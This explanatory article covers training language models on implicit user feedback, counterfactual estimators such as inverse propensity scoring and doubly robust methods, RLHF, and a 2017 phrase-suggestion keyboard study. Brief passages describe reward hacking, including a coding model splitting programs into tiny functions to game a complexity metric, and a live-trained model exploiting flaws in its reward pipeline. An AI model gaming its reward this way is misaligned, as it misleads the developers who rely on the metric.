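# Training language models on what users do: implicit feedback, counterfactual learning and RLHF

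## Background: predicting text and learning from the people who use it

Much of the software people write with now suggests text. A phone keyboard suggests the next word, a code editor suggests the rest of a function, and a chatbot writes whole answers. People accept some of this text, edit some of it and ignore the rest, and the software can record what they do. Engineers can use that record to train the language model that produced the text, so that its next version offers more of what people accept. A small 2017 experiment did this for a keyboard that suggested phrases for restaurant reviews, and by 2026 coding tools were doing it live. The practice is closely related to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually relies on people paid to judge a model's answers.

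Records of use are plentiful and easy to collect, but harder to interpret. Someone who ignores a suggestion may have disliked it or never looked at it.

### Prediction

A language model assigns a probability to each word that could come next, given the words so far. (Strictly, it works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The probability of a longer text is the product of these steps, which the RLHF Book's *Definitions*, the glossary of a textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, writes as

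$$P(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Suppose a model gives "i" a probability of 0.1 as the first word of a review, then "love" 0.2, "this" 0.3 and "place" 0.5. The probability of the whole phrase is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.003.

The first stage of training adjusts the model to give high probability to text that people wrote. The loss for each word is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3, and 0.2 gives 1.6. This objective doesn't account for anyone who might use the output. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes how Google trains the small next-word models for its Gboard keyboard on public or synthetic text, and then on what users type, which gives the models more text to match.

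### Likely text and wanted text

When someone starts writing a restaurant review on a phone, "I love this place" is a reasonable prediction of how it will begin. But *Counterfactual Language Model Adaptation for Suggesting Phrases* (Arnold, Chang and Kalai, 2017) points out that the writer might prefer "This was truly a wonderful experience", a much less likely phrase that they may not have thought of.

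In a clearer example from their keyboard, one writer had typed "the food was really tasty. it was definitely a", and the screen offered three continuations. The language model gave the middle one about 1,000 times the probability of the one on the right, but the writer tapped the right-hand one three times, inserting "nice change from".

An earlier lab study helps to explain why. Arnold, Gajos and Kalai, in *On Suggesting Phrases vs. Predicting Words for Mobile Text Composition*, had twenty students write reviews with a keyboard that suggested either single words or whole phrases. The students took a single word as a guess at what they were about to type, and a phrase more as an idea about what to say. An idea, unlike a guess, can be good even if the writer would never have typed it unprompted. The system chose phrases for being likely, and the students disliked many of them for being generic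 or trite.

Google's engineers ran into the same problem with Smart Reply, a feature that proposes short answers to emails. Their early prototype suggested "I love you" in reply to almost anything. Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015) explains that the system was doing what it had been trained to do, because "I love you" is a very common reply and therefore a safe guess when the model was unsure. The engineers fixed this by dividing each reply's probability after the given message by its probability after messages of all kinds. With invented numbers, if "I love you" has a probability of 0.02 both after a message about a meeting and overall, its ratio is 1. If "How about Tuesday?" has a probability of 0.01 after the same message and 0.0005 overall, its ratio is 20, so it ranks higher. This correction came from the engineers' own idea of a useful reply, whereas a system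 that learns from users gets its corrections from their choices.

### From one suggestion to one log entry

The review writer's three taps leave a trace. The keyboard had drawn a six-word phrase, partly at random, in response to the words on the screen. Arnold, Chang and Kalai (2017), in *Learning to Suggest Phrases*, the workshop version of the same study, define the resulting log entry as a record of four parts:

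| Part of the entry | In this case |
|---|---|
| Context | the words typed so far |
| Text shown | a six-word phrase that starts "nice change from" |
| Probability of showing it | 0.0007 |
| User's reaction, as a number | 3 (words accepted) |

The 0.0007 is an invented figure, but the study calculates probabilities the same way. The system builds a phrase word by word, so the probability of a six-word phrase is the product of its six word probabilities. If each is 0.3, the result is 0.3⁶ ≈ 0.0007. This probability is the propensity of the output, and the system has to store it when it produces the phrase.

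In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, the keyboard's model is called a *policy*, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability in a given context. Every language model is a policy in this sense. Engineers judge a policy by the rewards its outputs earn rather than by how well it predicts a body of text. The *reward* is the number they assign to an output once they know how the user reacted. Here it is one point per accepted word, though Arnold and colleagues mention writing speed and an annotator's rating of quality as alternatives.

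The entry records a reward for one phrase and nothing about the phrases the keyboard might have shown instead. This is called *bandit feedback*, after slot machines, whose players see what the arm they pulled pays but learn nothing about the other arms. In ordinary supervised training, the data contain a correct answer, so a developer can score any output against it. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, treat this as the fundamental difference between the two kinds of learning. The difference is large for text because there are so many possible outputs. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, use a vocabulary of 30,000 words to illustrate machine translation. A vocabulary of that size allows about 7 × 10²⁶ six-word phrases, of which the keyboard shows three at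 a time.

The *logging policy* is the deployed system whose outputs were logged along with users' reactions to them. Arnold and colleagues call it the reference policy, which is easily confused with the reference model in RLHF, though the two serve different purposes. Swaminathan and Joachims describe the logged data as biased, because they over-represent the outputs the logging policy favoured, and incomplete, because they lack feedback on the rest.

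An engineer with a new model in mind therefore can't just look up in the log how it would have done. One way to find out is an A/B test, which gives some users the new model and others the old one, but every new candidate then needs its own test. The alternative is to reuse the log. Data are *on-policy* for a model when that same model produced the outputs, and *off-policy* when an earlier or different model did. A single update is enough to turn the first into the second. (Writers on RLHF are often less strict. According to the RLHF Book, they also count as on-policy the text that a model produced just before its preference training began.)

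Practitioners disagree about whether to train on stored feedback or to keep updating a live system on new feedback. Kreutzer and colleagues recommended storing the feedback and training offline. They considered it too risky to update a live system directly on its users' feedback, some of which may be hostile or unrepresentative, and gave the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users had steered it into abusive posts. The company behind the code editor Cursor instead uses fresh feedback to train Tab, its model for suggesting edits. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains that the training method needs samples from the policy being improved, so the company releases each new version to users and collects their reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours per round. The risk that Kreutzer and colleagues describe remains, but a company can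 test each new version before releasing it, as Cursor does with its coding agent, Composer, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues).

### What people do and what they say

Users give *implicit feedback* in the course of their work when they accept, edit, copy or ignore a model's output, such as a suggested phrase. *Explicit feedback* comes from users or paid annotators who rate or compare outputs, with stars, thumbs or rankings.

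To get explicit feedback, a company must pay annotators or interrupt users, and most users decline. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 1–3% for users who give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and earlier evidence that frequent requests for ratings make people less satisfied. Companies can collect implicit feedback without asking for it. Cursor's Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day, and although many of these lead to no visible suggestion, the company still gets far more reactions than it could buy.

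Explicit feedback has the advantage that it can be clearly negative, as a low rating is. Researchers have typically read implicit feedback as positive only, according to *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of how people steer their recommendation feeds. A user who doesn't copy an answer may still have found it useful, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*. They model a copy as the product of two yes-or-no quantities, whether the user liked the answer and whether the user was inclined to act on it. If the product is zero, nobody can tell from the log which factor was zero. People often copy good factual answers but rarely copy conversational ones, even when they enjoyed them.

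Explicit feedback has gaps too. It leaves out the 97% or more of users who did not click, and an engineer can't tell from a bare thumbs-down what was wrong. Raters don't agree especially well, either. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, a machine-translation study that Kreutzer and colleagues summarize found agreement of 0.51 for five-point ratings and 0.39 for choices between two translations. Judging a suggestion in the abstract is also quite different from meeting it in the middle of writing a sentence, and a keyboard maker wants to know how the writer reacts.

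Chat blurs the line between explicit and implicit feedback because people react in words. A user who replies "no, I asked for a table" is criticizing the output, but this still counts as implicit feedback because the user's aim is to get the work done. Such messages carry more information than a click. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) treats them as possible signs that an answer was wrong, missed an instruction or did not suit the user. It is less clear whether they make good training data. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that using the content of these messages helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Chang and colleagues studied fainter signals, recording mouse movements and, by webcam, where people looked. With these signals, a model picked the answer a user preferred 64% of the time, compared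 with 55% from the text alone.

### RLHF in brief

RLHF developed around explicit feedback. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the early recipe used for OpenAI's InstructGPT. Developers first teach a model trained on web text to follow instructions by showing it examples. They then collect human comparisons between pairs of answers, for about 33,000 prompts in InstructGPT's case, and use them to train a *reward model*, which predicts the feedback an output would receive. On about 31,000 other prompts, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The algorithm also penalizes the language model for moving too far from the starting model, because the score only approximates what people want. *Reward hacking* is raising the measured reward without doing what its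 designers wanted it to measure, as when a coding model splits a program into artificially small functions to do well on a complexity metric.

### The loop

A team that trains on its users' behaviour can combine these methods in a loop. It records what the model showed, how probable that output was, and what the user did. From old records it can estimate how a different model would have done, using inverse propensity scoring, which gives a logged reward more weight if the new model would have been more likely than the old one to show the same text. The team decides what reward each reaction earns, including no reaction, and corrects as far as it can for users who were content but gave no sign of it. Then it updates the model, releases it and starts recording again. At Cursor, one cycle for Composer takes about five hours.

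Each of these steps can go wrong. A system that always shows its single best guess cannot learn how users would have responded to anything else. A carelessly chosen reward allows reward hacking, and a model that trains on live users can exploit a flaw anywhere between the user's click and the final reward value. The system can also change what users do. To keep the mathematics manageable, Arnold and colleagues assumed that earlier suggestions don't affect what a writer types next. They acknowledged that this was a simplification, and several writers in their study reported that the suggestions had given them ideas about what to write.

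## Estimating from old logs how a new model would do

Suppose a keyboard can suggest only two phrases, A and B, and always in the same situation. Its logging policy shows A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. An engineer has built a new policy that reverses these probabilities, and wants to know before releasing it how often users would accept its suggestions. The log holds 1,000 displays (the numbers are invented):

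| Phrase | Times shown | Times accepted | Acceptance rate | Old probability | New probability | New ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 80 | 10% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| B | 200 | 60 | 30% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |

Users who saw B were three times as likely to accept it as those who saw A, but A collected 80 acceptances to B's 60 because the keyboard showed it four times as often. A model trained to imitate accepted suggestions would therefore learn to give A a higher probability than B.

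With only two phrases, the engineer could compare their acceptance rates. But most phrases in real text appear in a log at most once, so they have no rate to compare. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) gives the same answer without calculating a rate for any phrase.

### Reweighting the log

IPS multiplies each logged reward by an *importance weight*, which is the new policy's probability of the output divided by the logging policy's probability of it. It then averages the results:

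$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i \, \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the context, $y_i$ the text shown, $r_i$ the reward, $\pi$ the new policy and $\pi_0$ the logging policy. The denominator is the logged propensity. An acceptance of A counts for 0.25 and an acceptance of B for 4, because the new policy would show A a quarter as often and B four times as often. The new policy's estimated acceptance rate is (80 × 0.25 + 60 × 4)/1000 = 0.26. The old policy's rate is 0.14, from 140 acceptances in 1,000 displays. Multiplying each acceptance rate by its new probability and adding the results gives the same estimate: 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.26.

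The method works because the logging policy's probability cancels. In any context $x$, the average weighted reward over the outputs that the logging policy produces is

$$\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

and the right-hand side is the new policy's average reward. So the estimate is *unbiased*: any one log may put it too high or too low, but over many logs the errors average out to zero.

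The cancellation fails where $\pi_0$ is zero. London and Sandler (2018), in *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, therefore assume that the logging policy gives every output some probability in every context. It is enough for this to hold for the outputs the new policy might show. If the keyboard had always shown A, each display of A would have a weight of 0.2 and the estimate would be 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02, however much users might have liked B. (Many deployed text systems do always show their best guess, and they need other methods.)

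### Where the method comes from

Statisticians have used such weights in surveys since the 1950s to make up for people who are less likely to respond. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) applied them to online advertising in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, using the system that places ads beside search results on Microsoft's Bing. Testing a change on live traffic typically took a couple of months, so they wanted to estimate its effect from data they already had.

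Their logs could mislead in the same way as the raw counts for A and B. The second ad on a page got clicks 7.5% of the time when the system rated the top ad as likely to attract clicks, and 6.2% of the time otherwise, so a strong top ad seemed to help the one below it. But when they split the pages by the system's rating of the second ad itself, the second ad got fewer clicks under a strong top ad in both groups. The overall pattern probably arose because people who are shopping click on more ads of every kind.

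To fix this, the team randomized the minimum score an ad needs to appear in the prominent positions above the search results. On each page, they multiplied the minimum by a random factor, usually between 0.52 and 1.74. They collected 22 million result pages over five weeks and reweighted them to estimate the effects of other minimums. They also lowered the minimum by about 18% on a separate slice of traffic, and the measured results closely matched the estimates. The randomization slightly increased the number of prominent ads per page but did not significantly change clicks or revenue.

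This is good evidence for the method because the team checked its predictions against live traffic. But it is an easy case because there was only one random number per page. The estimates also apply only if users and advertisers don't change their behaviour in response to the new system, an assumption Bottou and colleagues stated.

### Rare outputs and long phrases

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any particular log. In the two-phrase example, the standard error of the 0.26 is about 0.030. If the engineer released the new policy and watched 1,000 displays, the standard error would be 0.014. The old policy's log would have to contain nearly 4,700 displays to give the same precision, because each display of B counts as four.

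Engineers often summarize this loss as an *effective sample size*, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the two-phrase log, this is 1000²/3250 ≈ 308. *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), a study of ad ranking at Meta, treats an effective sample size far below the number of log entries as a warning that a few entries dominate the result.

Rare outputs make this much worse. If the keyboard had shown B with a probability of 0.01, then 1,000 displays would include about ten of B and about three acceptances, each with a weight of 80. One more or one fewer acceptance would change the estimate by 0.08.

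Nearly every text output is rare, because word probabilities multiply. The six-word phrase in the review writer's log entry has a propensity of 0.0007, or about 0.3 per word. If the new model gives each word a probability of 0.6, the phrase's weight is 2⁶ = 64. A 20-word phrase with the same ratio would have a weight of over a million. Even if the new model makes each word only 5% more probable, a 100-word answer gets a weight of about 130, and if it makes each word 5% less probable, the weight is about 0.006.

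Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, give a formula for this growth. If the ratios for different words are independent and each has variance $\delta$, the weight of an $H$-word text has variance

$$(1+\delta)^H - 1$$

If the ratio for a single word typically differs from 1 by about 10% ($\delta = 0.01$), the variance is 0.06 for six words, 1.7 for a hundred and about 21,000 for a thousand.

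The same problem arises when developers train large language models by reinforcement learning and reuse answers written by a slightly older version of the model. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) says the exact correction for whole answers is usually unworkable because the probabilities have a huge range and variance. Developers therefore accept some bias. One popular algorithm, GRPO, weights each word by its own ratio, without accounting for how likely the new model would have been to write the words before it. Another, GSPO, uses the geometric mean of the ratios, so a weight of 130 for a 100-word answer becomes 1.05.

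Zhang and colleagues instead weight each word by the product of the ratios up to and including it, leaving out the later ratios because they would only add noise. They prove this is unbiased when the score for a word depends only on the text so far. In their experiments they gave every word the score of the whole answer, which the proof does not cover, and clipped the weights. Their method still had the best average results on competition mathematics for both model sizes they tried.

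Another way to keep weights small is to choose among fewer options. In *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025) leave the language model unchanged and train a small policy that chooses a prompt for each user. They compute weights for groups of similar sentences, so that a click on one sentence also counts as evidence about similar ones. This adds some bias, since similar sentences don't always earn the same reward. In a test on personalized film descriptions, they report a fivefold gain in performance.

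### Clipping

The most common remedy for large weights is to cap them at a maximum $M$, replacing each weight $w$ with $\min(M, w)$, so that no single entry can dominate the estimate. In the two-phrase log, capping the weights at 2 halves the standard error, from 0.030 to 0.015.

Clipping also makes the estimate much too low. The weight of B falls from 4 to 2, so the estimate becomes (80 × 0.25 + 60 × 2)/1000 = 0.14. This equals the old policy's figure, so the engineer would conclude that the new policy brings no gain. The bias of 0.12 is four times the standard error that clipping was meant to reduce.

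London and Sandler point out that when rewards are never negative, clipping can only lower an estimate. A new policy that still looks better after clipping therefore probably is better, but clipping may also hide a real improvement. It lowers estimates most for policies that favour outputs the old system seldom showed, which are often the ones an engineer most wants to test.

The choice of cap strongly affects the estimate. Swaminathan and Joachims suggest setting it to the largest propensity in the log divided by the smallest. Here that gives 0.8/0.2 = 4, which leaves the estimate unchanged. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) derives a formula that sets the cap separately for each candidate policy, balancing bias against variance.

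Bottou and colleagues instead set any weight above the cap to zero, then worked out how much the estimate might be missing. With a cap of 2, the two-phrase log loses all its displays of B, and the estimate falls to 0.02. The remaining weights average 0.2, while a full set averages about 1, so the removed displays represent 80% of what the new policy would show. The acceptance rate for those displays could be anything from 0 to 1, so the true value lies between 0.02 and 0.82, before allowing for sampling error. The engineer can tell from this wide range that collecting more data from the same keyboard won't help, and that the keyboard needs to show B more often.

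### Searching for the best policy

Engineers usually want to find the best policy among a great many, but the one with the highest estimate may just have been overestimated by chance.

Suppose the keyboard had a third phrase, C, which it showed with probability 0.001. C appeared once in the log, and the user accepted it. For a policy that always shows C, that entry has a weight of 1,000, so the unclipped estimate is 1,000/1,000 = 1. This is an estimated acceptance rate of 100%, based on a single acceptance.

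Swaminathan and Joachims dealt with this by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. Their principle, *counterfactual risk minimisation*, chooses the policy that maximizes

$$\hat V^M(\pi) - \lambda \sqrt{\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\pi)}{n}}$$

where $\hat V^M$ is the clipped estimate, $\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}$ is the variance of the weighted rewards in the log, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. (They wrote it as minimizing a loss, which is equivalent.) The square root is the standard error. For the policy that always shows C it equals 1, so with $\lambda = 1$ the score drops from 1 to 0. The policy that shows B 80% of the time scores 0.26 − 0.03 = 0.23 and wins. The penalty biases the choice towards policies resembling the old one, about which the log has more to say. In return, the chosen policy is less likely to disappoint.

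They built the principle into a training algorithm called POEM and tested it in 2015 on four standard data sets in which each item can carry several labels. Such data come with correct answers, so the researchers could simulate a log and then check the results exactly. As the logging policy they used a simple classifier trained on 5% of the data. It went through the training items four times, choosing labels at random according to its own probabilities, and the log recorded only how many labels it got wrong each time, not which ones. The table gives the average number of wrong labels per test item over ten runs:

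| | Scene (6 labels) | Yeast (14) | TMC (22) | LYRL (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 1.543 | 5.547 | 3.445 | 1.463 |
| Clipped IPS, no penalty | 1.193 | 4.635 | 2.808 | 0.921 |
| POEM | 1.168 | 4.480 | 2.197 | 0.918 |
| Trained on all the correct answers | 0.659 | 2.822 | 1.189 | 0.222 |

POEM made 19% to 37% fewer errors than the system whose log it learned from. Most of that gain came from the weights. The penalty removed a further 22% of errors on TMC but only 0.3% to 3% on the other three datasets, though all the differences were statistically significant. The penalty mattered more when the researchers trained with a faster method that used small batches of data. On Scene, IPS then had an error of 1.519, barely better than the logging policy, while POEM had an error of 1.143.

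The last row shows how much less information a log contains than a set of correct answers. On LYRL, the classifier trained on the full set of correct answers made less than a quarter of POEM's errors. The simulation was also easier than real use, because the feedback was always accurate and the propensities were known exactly.

London and Sandler later replaced the variance penalty with a simpler one that discourages the new model's parameters from moving far from those of the logging policy. This also keeps the importance weights near 1. In their tests, it was competitive with the variance penalty and took less computation.

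### Self-normalisation

POEM could still overrate a policy that had memorized the log, a weakness its creators described later the same year. Suppose each of the 1,000 displays of A and B happened in a different context, as it would with real text, but context does not affect what people accept. No policy can then do better than always showing B, which averages 0.30. A policy that has memorized the log shows, in each context, whatever the keyboard showed there. Its weights are 1/0.8 = 1.25 for A and 1/0.2 = 5 for B, so its estimate is (80 × 1.25 + 60 × 5)/1000 = 0.40, but its real average is 0.14. The variance penalty does not help much, because the standard error is only 0.04.

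The weights themselves reveal the problem. They should average about 1, and here they average 2. In Swaminathan and Joachims, in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, the remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of entries:

$$\hat V_{SN}(\pi) = \frac{\sum_i r_i w_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The memorizing policy now gets 400/2000 = 0.20 and always showing B gets 0.30, so the better policy scores higher. The estimate can no longer fall outside the range of the observed rewards. Ordinary overfitting is still possible. A policy that repeated only the accepted phrases and swapped all the others would score a perfect 1, and the engineer would need fresh log entries to detect the overfitting.

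Self-normalisation also makes the estimate for a single policy vary less. If B had happened to come up 220 times instead of 200, with the same acceptance rates, plain IPS would give 0.284 and self-normalised IPS 0.264. Self-normalisation adds a slight bias, which shrinks as the log grows.

In the same kind of experiment, the self-normalised version of POEM made fewer errors than the original on all four data sets, for example 3.88 wrong labels against 4.52 on Yeast. It also fixed a problem with how rewards are expressed. Adding a constant to every reward should not change which policy is best, but with plain IPS it can. If acceptance earns 0 and rejection −1, a policy that avoids every logged action gets an estimate of 0, the best possible. When the researchers shifted the scores this way on TMC, POEM's errors rose from 2.2 to 17.3 of the 22 labels, which is worse than guessing, while the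 self-normalised version's stayed at 2.1. The self-normalised version still needed the variance penalty. Without it, errors on TMC rose to 3.6, slightly more than the logging policy made.

### Adding a reward model

All these methods use only the rewards in the log. An engineer can also train a reward model on the log, use it to predict the rewards of the outputs the new policy would show, and average the predictions. This *direct method* needs no weights and has low variance, but errors in the reward model carry over into the estimate. Those errors are likely to be largest for outputs the old system rarely showed.

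Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combined the two approaches. Their estimator starts from the reward model's prediction and uses importance weights to correct it wherever the log shows it was wrong:

$$\hat V_{DR}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_y \pi(y \mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,y) + w_i\big(r_i - \hat r(x_i,y_i)\big)\Big]$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward. Say a poor reward model predicts acceptance rates of 0.15 for A and 0.20 for B. The direct method gives 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.19. In the log, A earned 40 fewer acceptances than predicted and B earned 20 more, so the correction is (−40 × 0.25 + 20 × 4)/1000 = 0.07. The total is 0.26 again.

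The estimator also works when the propensities are wrong but the reward model is right. If a software fault recorded both propensities as 0.5, the weights would become 0.4 and 1.6, and plain IPS would give 0.128, making the new policy look worse than the old one. But if the reward model correctly predicts 0.10 and 0.30, the correction averages zero and the estimate stays at 0.26. The method is called *doubly robust* because either the reward model or the propensities can be wrong, as long as the other is right. When both are somewhat wrong, the bias depends on the product of the two errors. For example, a reward model that is off by 0.1 and a propensity that is off by 10% give a bias of only about 0.01.

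The variance also falls if the reward model is reasonably good, because the weights now multiply only its prediction errors. In the two-phrase example, the standard error falls only from 0.030 to 0.026, because even a perfect model can't predict which individual users will accept.

Dudík and colleagues compared the methods on nine classification data sets with simulated logs. The direct method's estimates of a classifier's error rate had a bias of 0.06 to 0.28, while IPS and the doubly robust estimator had almost no bias. On the two smallest sets, IPS was so noisy that its typical error was larger than the direct method's, and the doubly robust estimator did better than both. On the other seven, the doubly robust estimator was either better than IPS or within 0.001 of it. The difference was larger when they trained new classifiers from the logs. For handwritten digits, one training algorithm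 produced a classifier with an error rate of 64% using IPS and 9% using the doubly robust estimates. On records of visits to a web portal, where they simulated the sampling, the doubly robust estimator reduced the typical error by 13.6% on average.

In Meta's advertising system, nobody knows the probability with which the system chose a given ad, because auctions, caching and targeting rules all intervene between the ranking model and the ad a user sees. Malmir and colleagues therefore estimate the weights by training a classifier to predict which policy a given display came from. In the two-phrase example, with equal numbers of displays from each policy, a good classifier would put the chance that a display of B came from the new policy at 0.8, and 0.8/0.2 recovers the weight of 4. They use these weights to train a reward model that is accurate for the ads the candidate policies would show.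 With a doubly robust correction added, this method picked the best candidate more often than any other they tried on production traffic. If too many of a candidate's choices have little support in the log, they recommend an A/B test instead.

The same weights can reduce the amount of data an A/B test needs. Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, observes that when two policies would show the same thing, the user's reaction adds noise without helping to determine which policy is better. An ordinary test still counts that reaction in full. Jeunen weights each display by the difference between the two policies' probabilities, divided by the overall probability of showing that output in the test. If the engineer ran the old and new keyboard policies side by side on equal shares of users, this would cut the variance of the estimated difference by about two-thirds.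 The reduction is larger for policies that overlap more, as successive versions of a product usually do.

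## Tuning a phrase-suggestion model on accepted suggestions

The 2017 keyboard experiment applied clipped IPS to data from real users of a language model. Arnold and colleagues had 74 people write restaurant reviews, logged which suggestions the keyboard showed and which ones the writers accepted, and used the log to fit a model with 13 adjustable weights. The model has few enough weights that we can see what it learned and how far the data support it.

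### Phrases as suggestions

The interface came from the 2016 lab study. It had three buttons, each showing one word with the next five words of a phrase below it in small blue text. The first tap on a button inserted the first word and each further tap inserted the next, so a writer could accept only the start of a phrase. Each student wrote four reviews, two with the blue preview and two without. The buttons worked identically in both conditions, so any difference in behaviour came from seeing the phrase.

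With the preview, 45% of the words in the reviews came from suggestions, compared with 28% without it. The students accepted more words at a time, an average of 2.8 instead of 1.5. They wrote no faster (20.0 words per minute against 20.9), because they inserted phrases quickly but paused longer before accepting one. Eleven students preferred single-word suggestions and nine preferred phrases.

These figures exclude the 19 reviews, out of 80, in which suggestions had supplied more than 95% of the text. In *Impacts of Predictive Text on Writing Content*, a doctoral dissertation that retells both studies, Arnold (2020) warns that the effects are probably overestimates, since the students may have overused a new feature out of curiosity or to please the experimenter.

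Arnold and colleagues concluded that the most accurate prediction isn't always the most valuable suggestion. For the 2017 study, they therefore defined a good system as one whose suggestions writers accept, and gave it one point for each accepted word. Finishing a half-typed word earned only the fraction of the vocabulary that starts with the letters already typed. For example, if 2% of words start with "re", completing "restaurant" after those two letters earned 0.02 points.

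### A model with adjustable preferences

The starting point was a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it, using counts from restaurant reviews on the website Yelp. On top of it the researchers put a *log-linear* model, which gives every candidate word $w$ a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(w \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f(w, x))}{\sum_{w'} \exp(\theta \cdot f(w', x))}$$

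The list $f$ describes the word by its log probability under the 5-gram model, whether it has six or more letters, and its part of speech. The list $\theta$ holds a weight for each of these features. The weight on the log probability acts as a power, and the other weights act as multipliers. A long-word weight of 1, for example, multiplies a long word's chances by $e$, about 2.7, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The paper gives examples of phrases that different weights produce at the start of a review:

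| Weights | Phrase |
|---|---|
| 5-gram model only, weight 1 | "i am a huge sucker for" |
| The same, plus 1 for long words | "another restaurant especially during sporting events" |
| The same, plus 3 for adjectives instead | "great local bar and traditional southern" |

The logging policy was a special case of this model, with a weight of 2 on the log probability and zero on everything else. Engineers call this sampling at a *temperature* of 0.5, where the temperature is one divided by the weight. It squares the probabilities and rescales them, so three words with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% end up with 78%, 20% and 2%. At a temperature of 1, the keyboard would have shown more odd, unwanted phrases. At a temperature of zero, it would always have picked the most likely word, as many commercial keyboards do. At 0.5, the phrases were sensible enough for writers to accept some of them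 and varied enough to learn from. The keyboard drew three new six-word phrases after every keystroke.

The researchers fitted the weights by maximizing the clipped IPS estimate, with importance weights capped at 10. They used BFGS, a standard optimization method that finds a maximum using the slope and an estimate of the curvature. Each accepted phrase moves the weights towards its own features. If it contains two long words where the current model would have produced 1.2 on average, it raises the long-word weight in proportion to the difference, 0.8, multiplied by its reward and its importance weight. A rejected phrase has a reward of zero, so it has no effect. An accepted phrase stops having an effect once its importance weight reaches the cap. For a six-word phrase, that happens when the new model gives each word about 1.5 times its probability under the logging policy, since $1.47^6 \approx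 10$. The cap therefore keeps the new model fairly close to the logging policy.

### A simulated writer

Before fitting the model to real writers, the researchers tried the method on a simulated one whose preferences they knew. Suppose the keyboard shows three phrases, and the writer was already going to type phrase $j$ with probability $p_j$ and something else with probability $p_\emptyset$. A writer who used the buttons only to save effort would accept each phrase with probability $p_j$. The simulated writer also finds some phrases more desirable than others, by an amount $D_j$:

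$$a_j = \frac{p_j \exp(D_j)}{Z}, \qquad a_\emptyset = \frac{p_\emptyset}{Z}, \qquad Z = p_\emptyset + \sum_j p_j \exp(D_j)$$

Here $a_j$ is the probability of accepting phrase $j$ and $a_\emptyset$ the probability of rejecting all three. Suppose the three phrases have probabilities of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01, and only the third is desirable, with $D = 2$. Its chance of acceptance rises from 1% to 7%, and the chance of rejecting all three falls from 84% to 79%. Desirability thus makes writers more likely to accept a phrase close enough to what they meant instead of rejecting everything. But a phrase they would never have typed ($p_j = 0$) still has no chance of being accepted, which fits poorly with the finding that phrases can give people new ideas.

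The researchers took reviews that the 5-gram model had not seen, cut out a phrase, showed the simulated writer three phrases from the logging policy and recorded the choice. They fitted the new model to these choices and tested it on 500 other sentences. The new model soon learned to offer phrases the writer accepted more often. Its estimated rewards tracked the rewards it actually earned and were usually somewhat lower, as expected with clipping.

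This was an easy test, because each long word added ten points to a phrase's desirability for the simulated writer, multiplying its odds of being accepted by about 22,000. The third phrase above, with a single long word, would be accepted more than 99% of the time. The model also had a weight for exactly this preference. The simulation shows that the method can recover a strong preference that the model can express, but real writers' preferences may be weaker and harder to express.

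### Seventy-four reviews

The real writers were workers in the United States on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each earned $3.50 for a review of the restaurant chain Chipotle, written on a phone or by clicking the same keyboard on a computer screen. The instructions asked for an entertaining and colourful review, told the workers not to click on nonsense and promised a bonus for the best one. The reviews came to 5,125 words, and the keyboard made 29,958 suggestions:

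| Words accepted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 27,859 | 1,397 | 306 | 130 | 91 | 68 | 107 |

Writers accepted at least one word from only 7% of suggestions, yet suggestions supplied 3,745 words, or 73% of the text. Both figures can be true because the keyboard replaced its phrases after every keystroke, so anyone typing a long word by hand passed over many sets of suggestions. The average reward was 0.125 words per suggestion (3,745/29,958).

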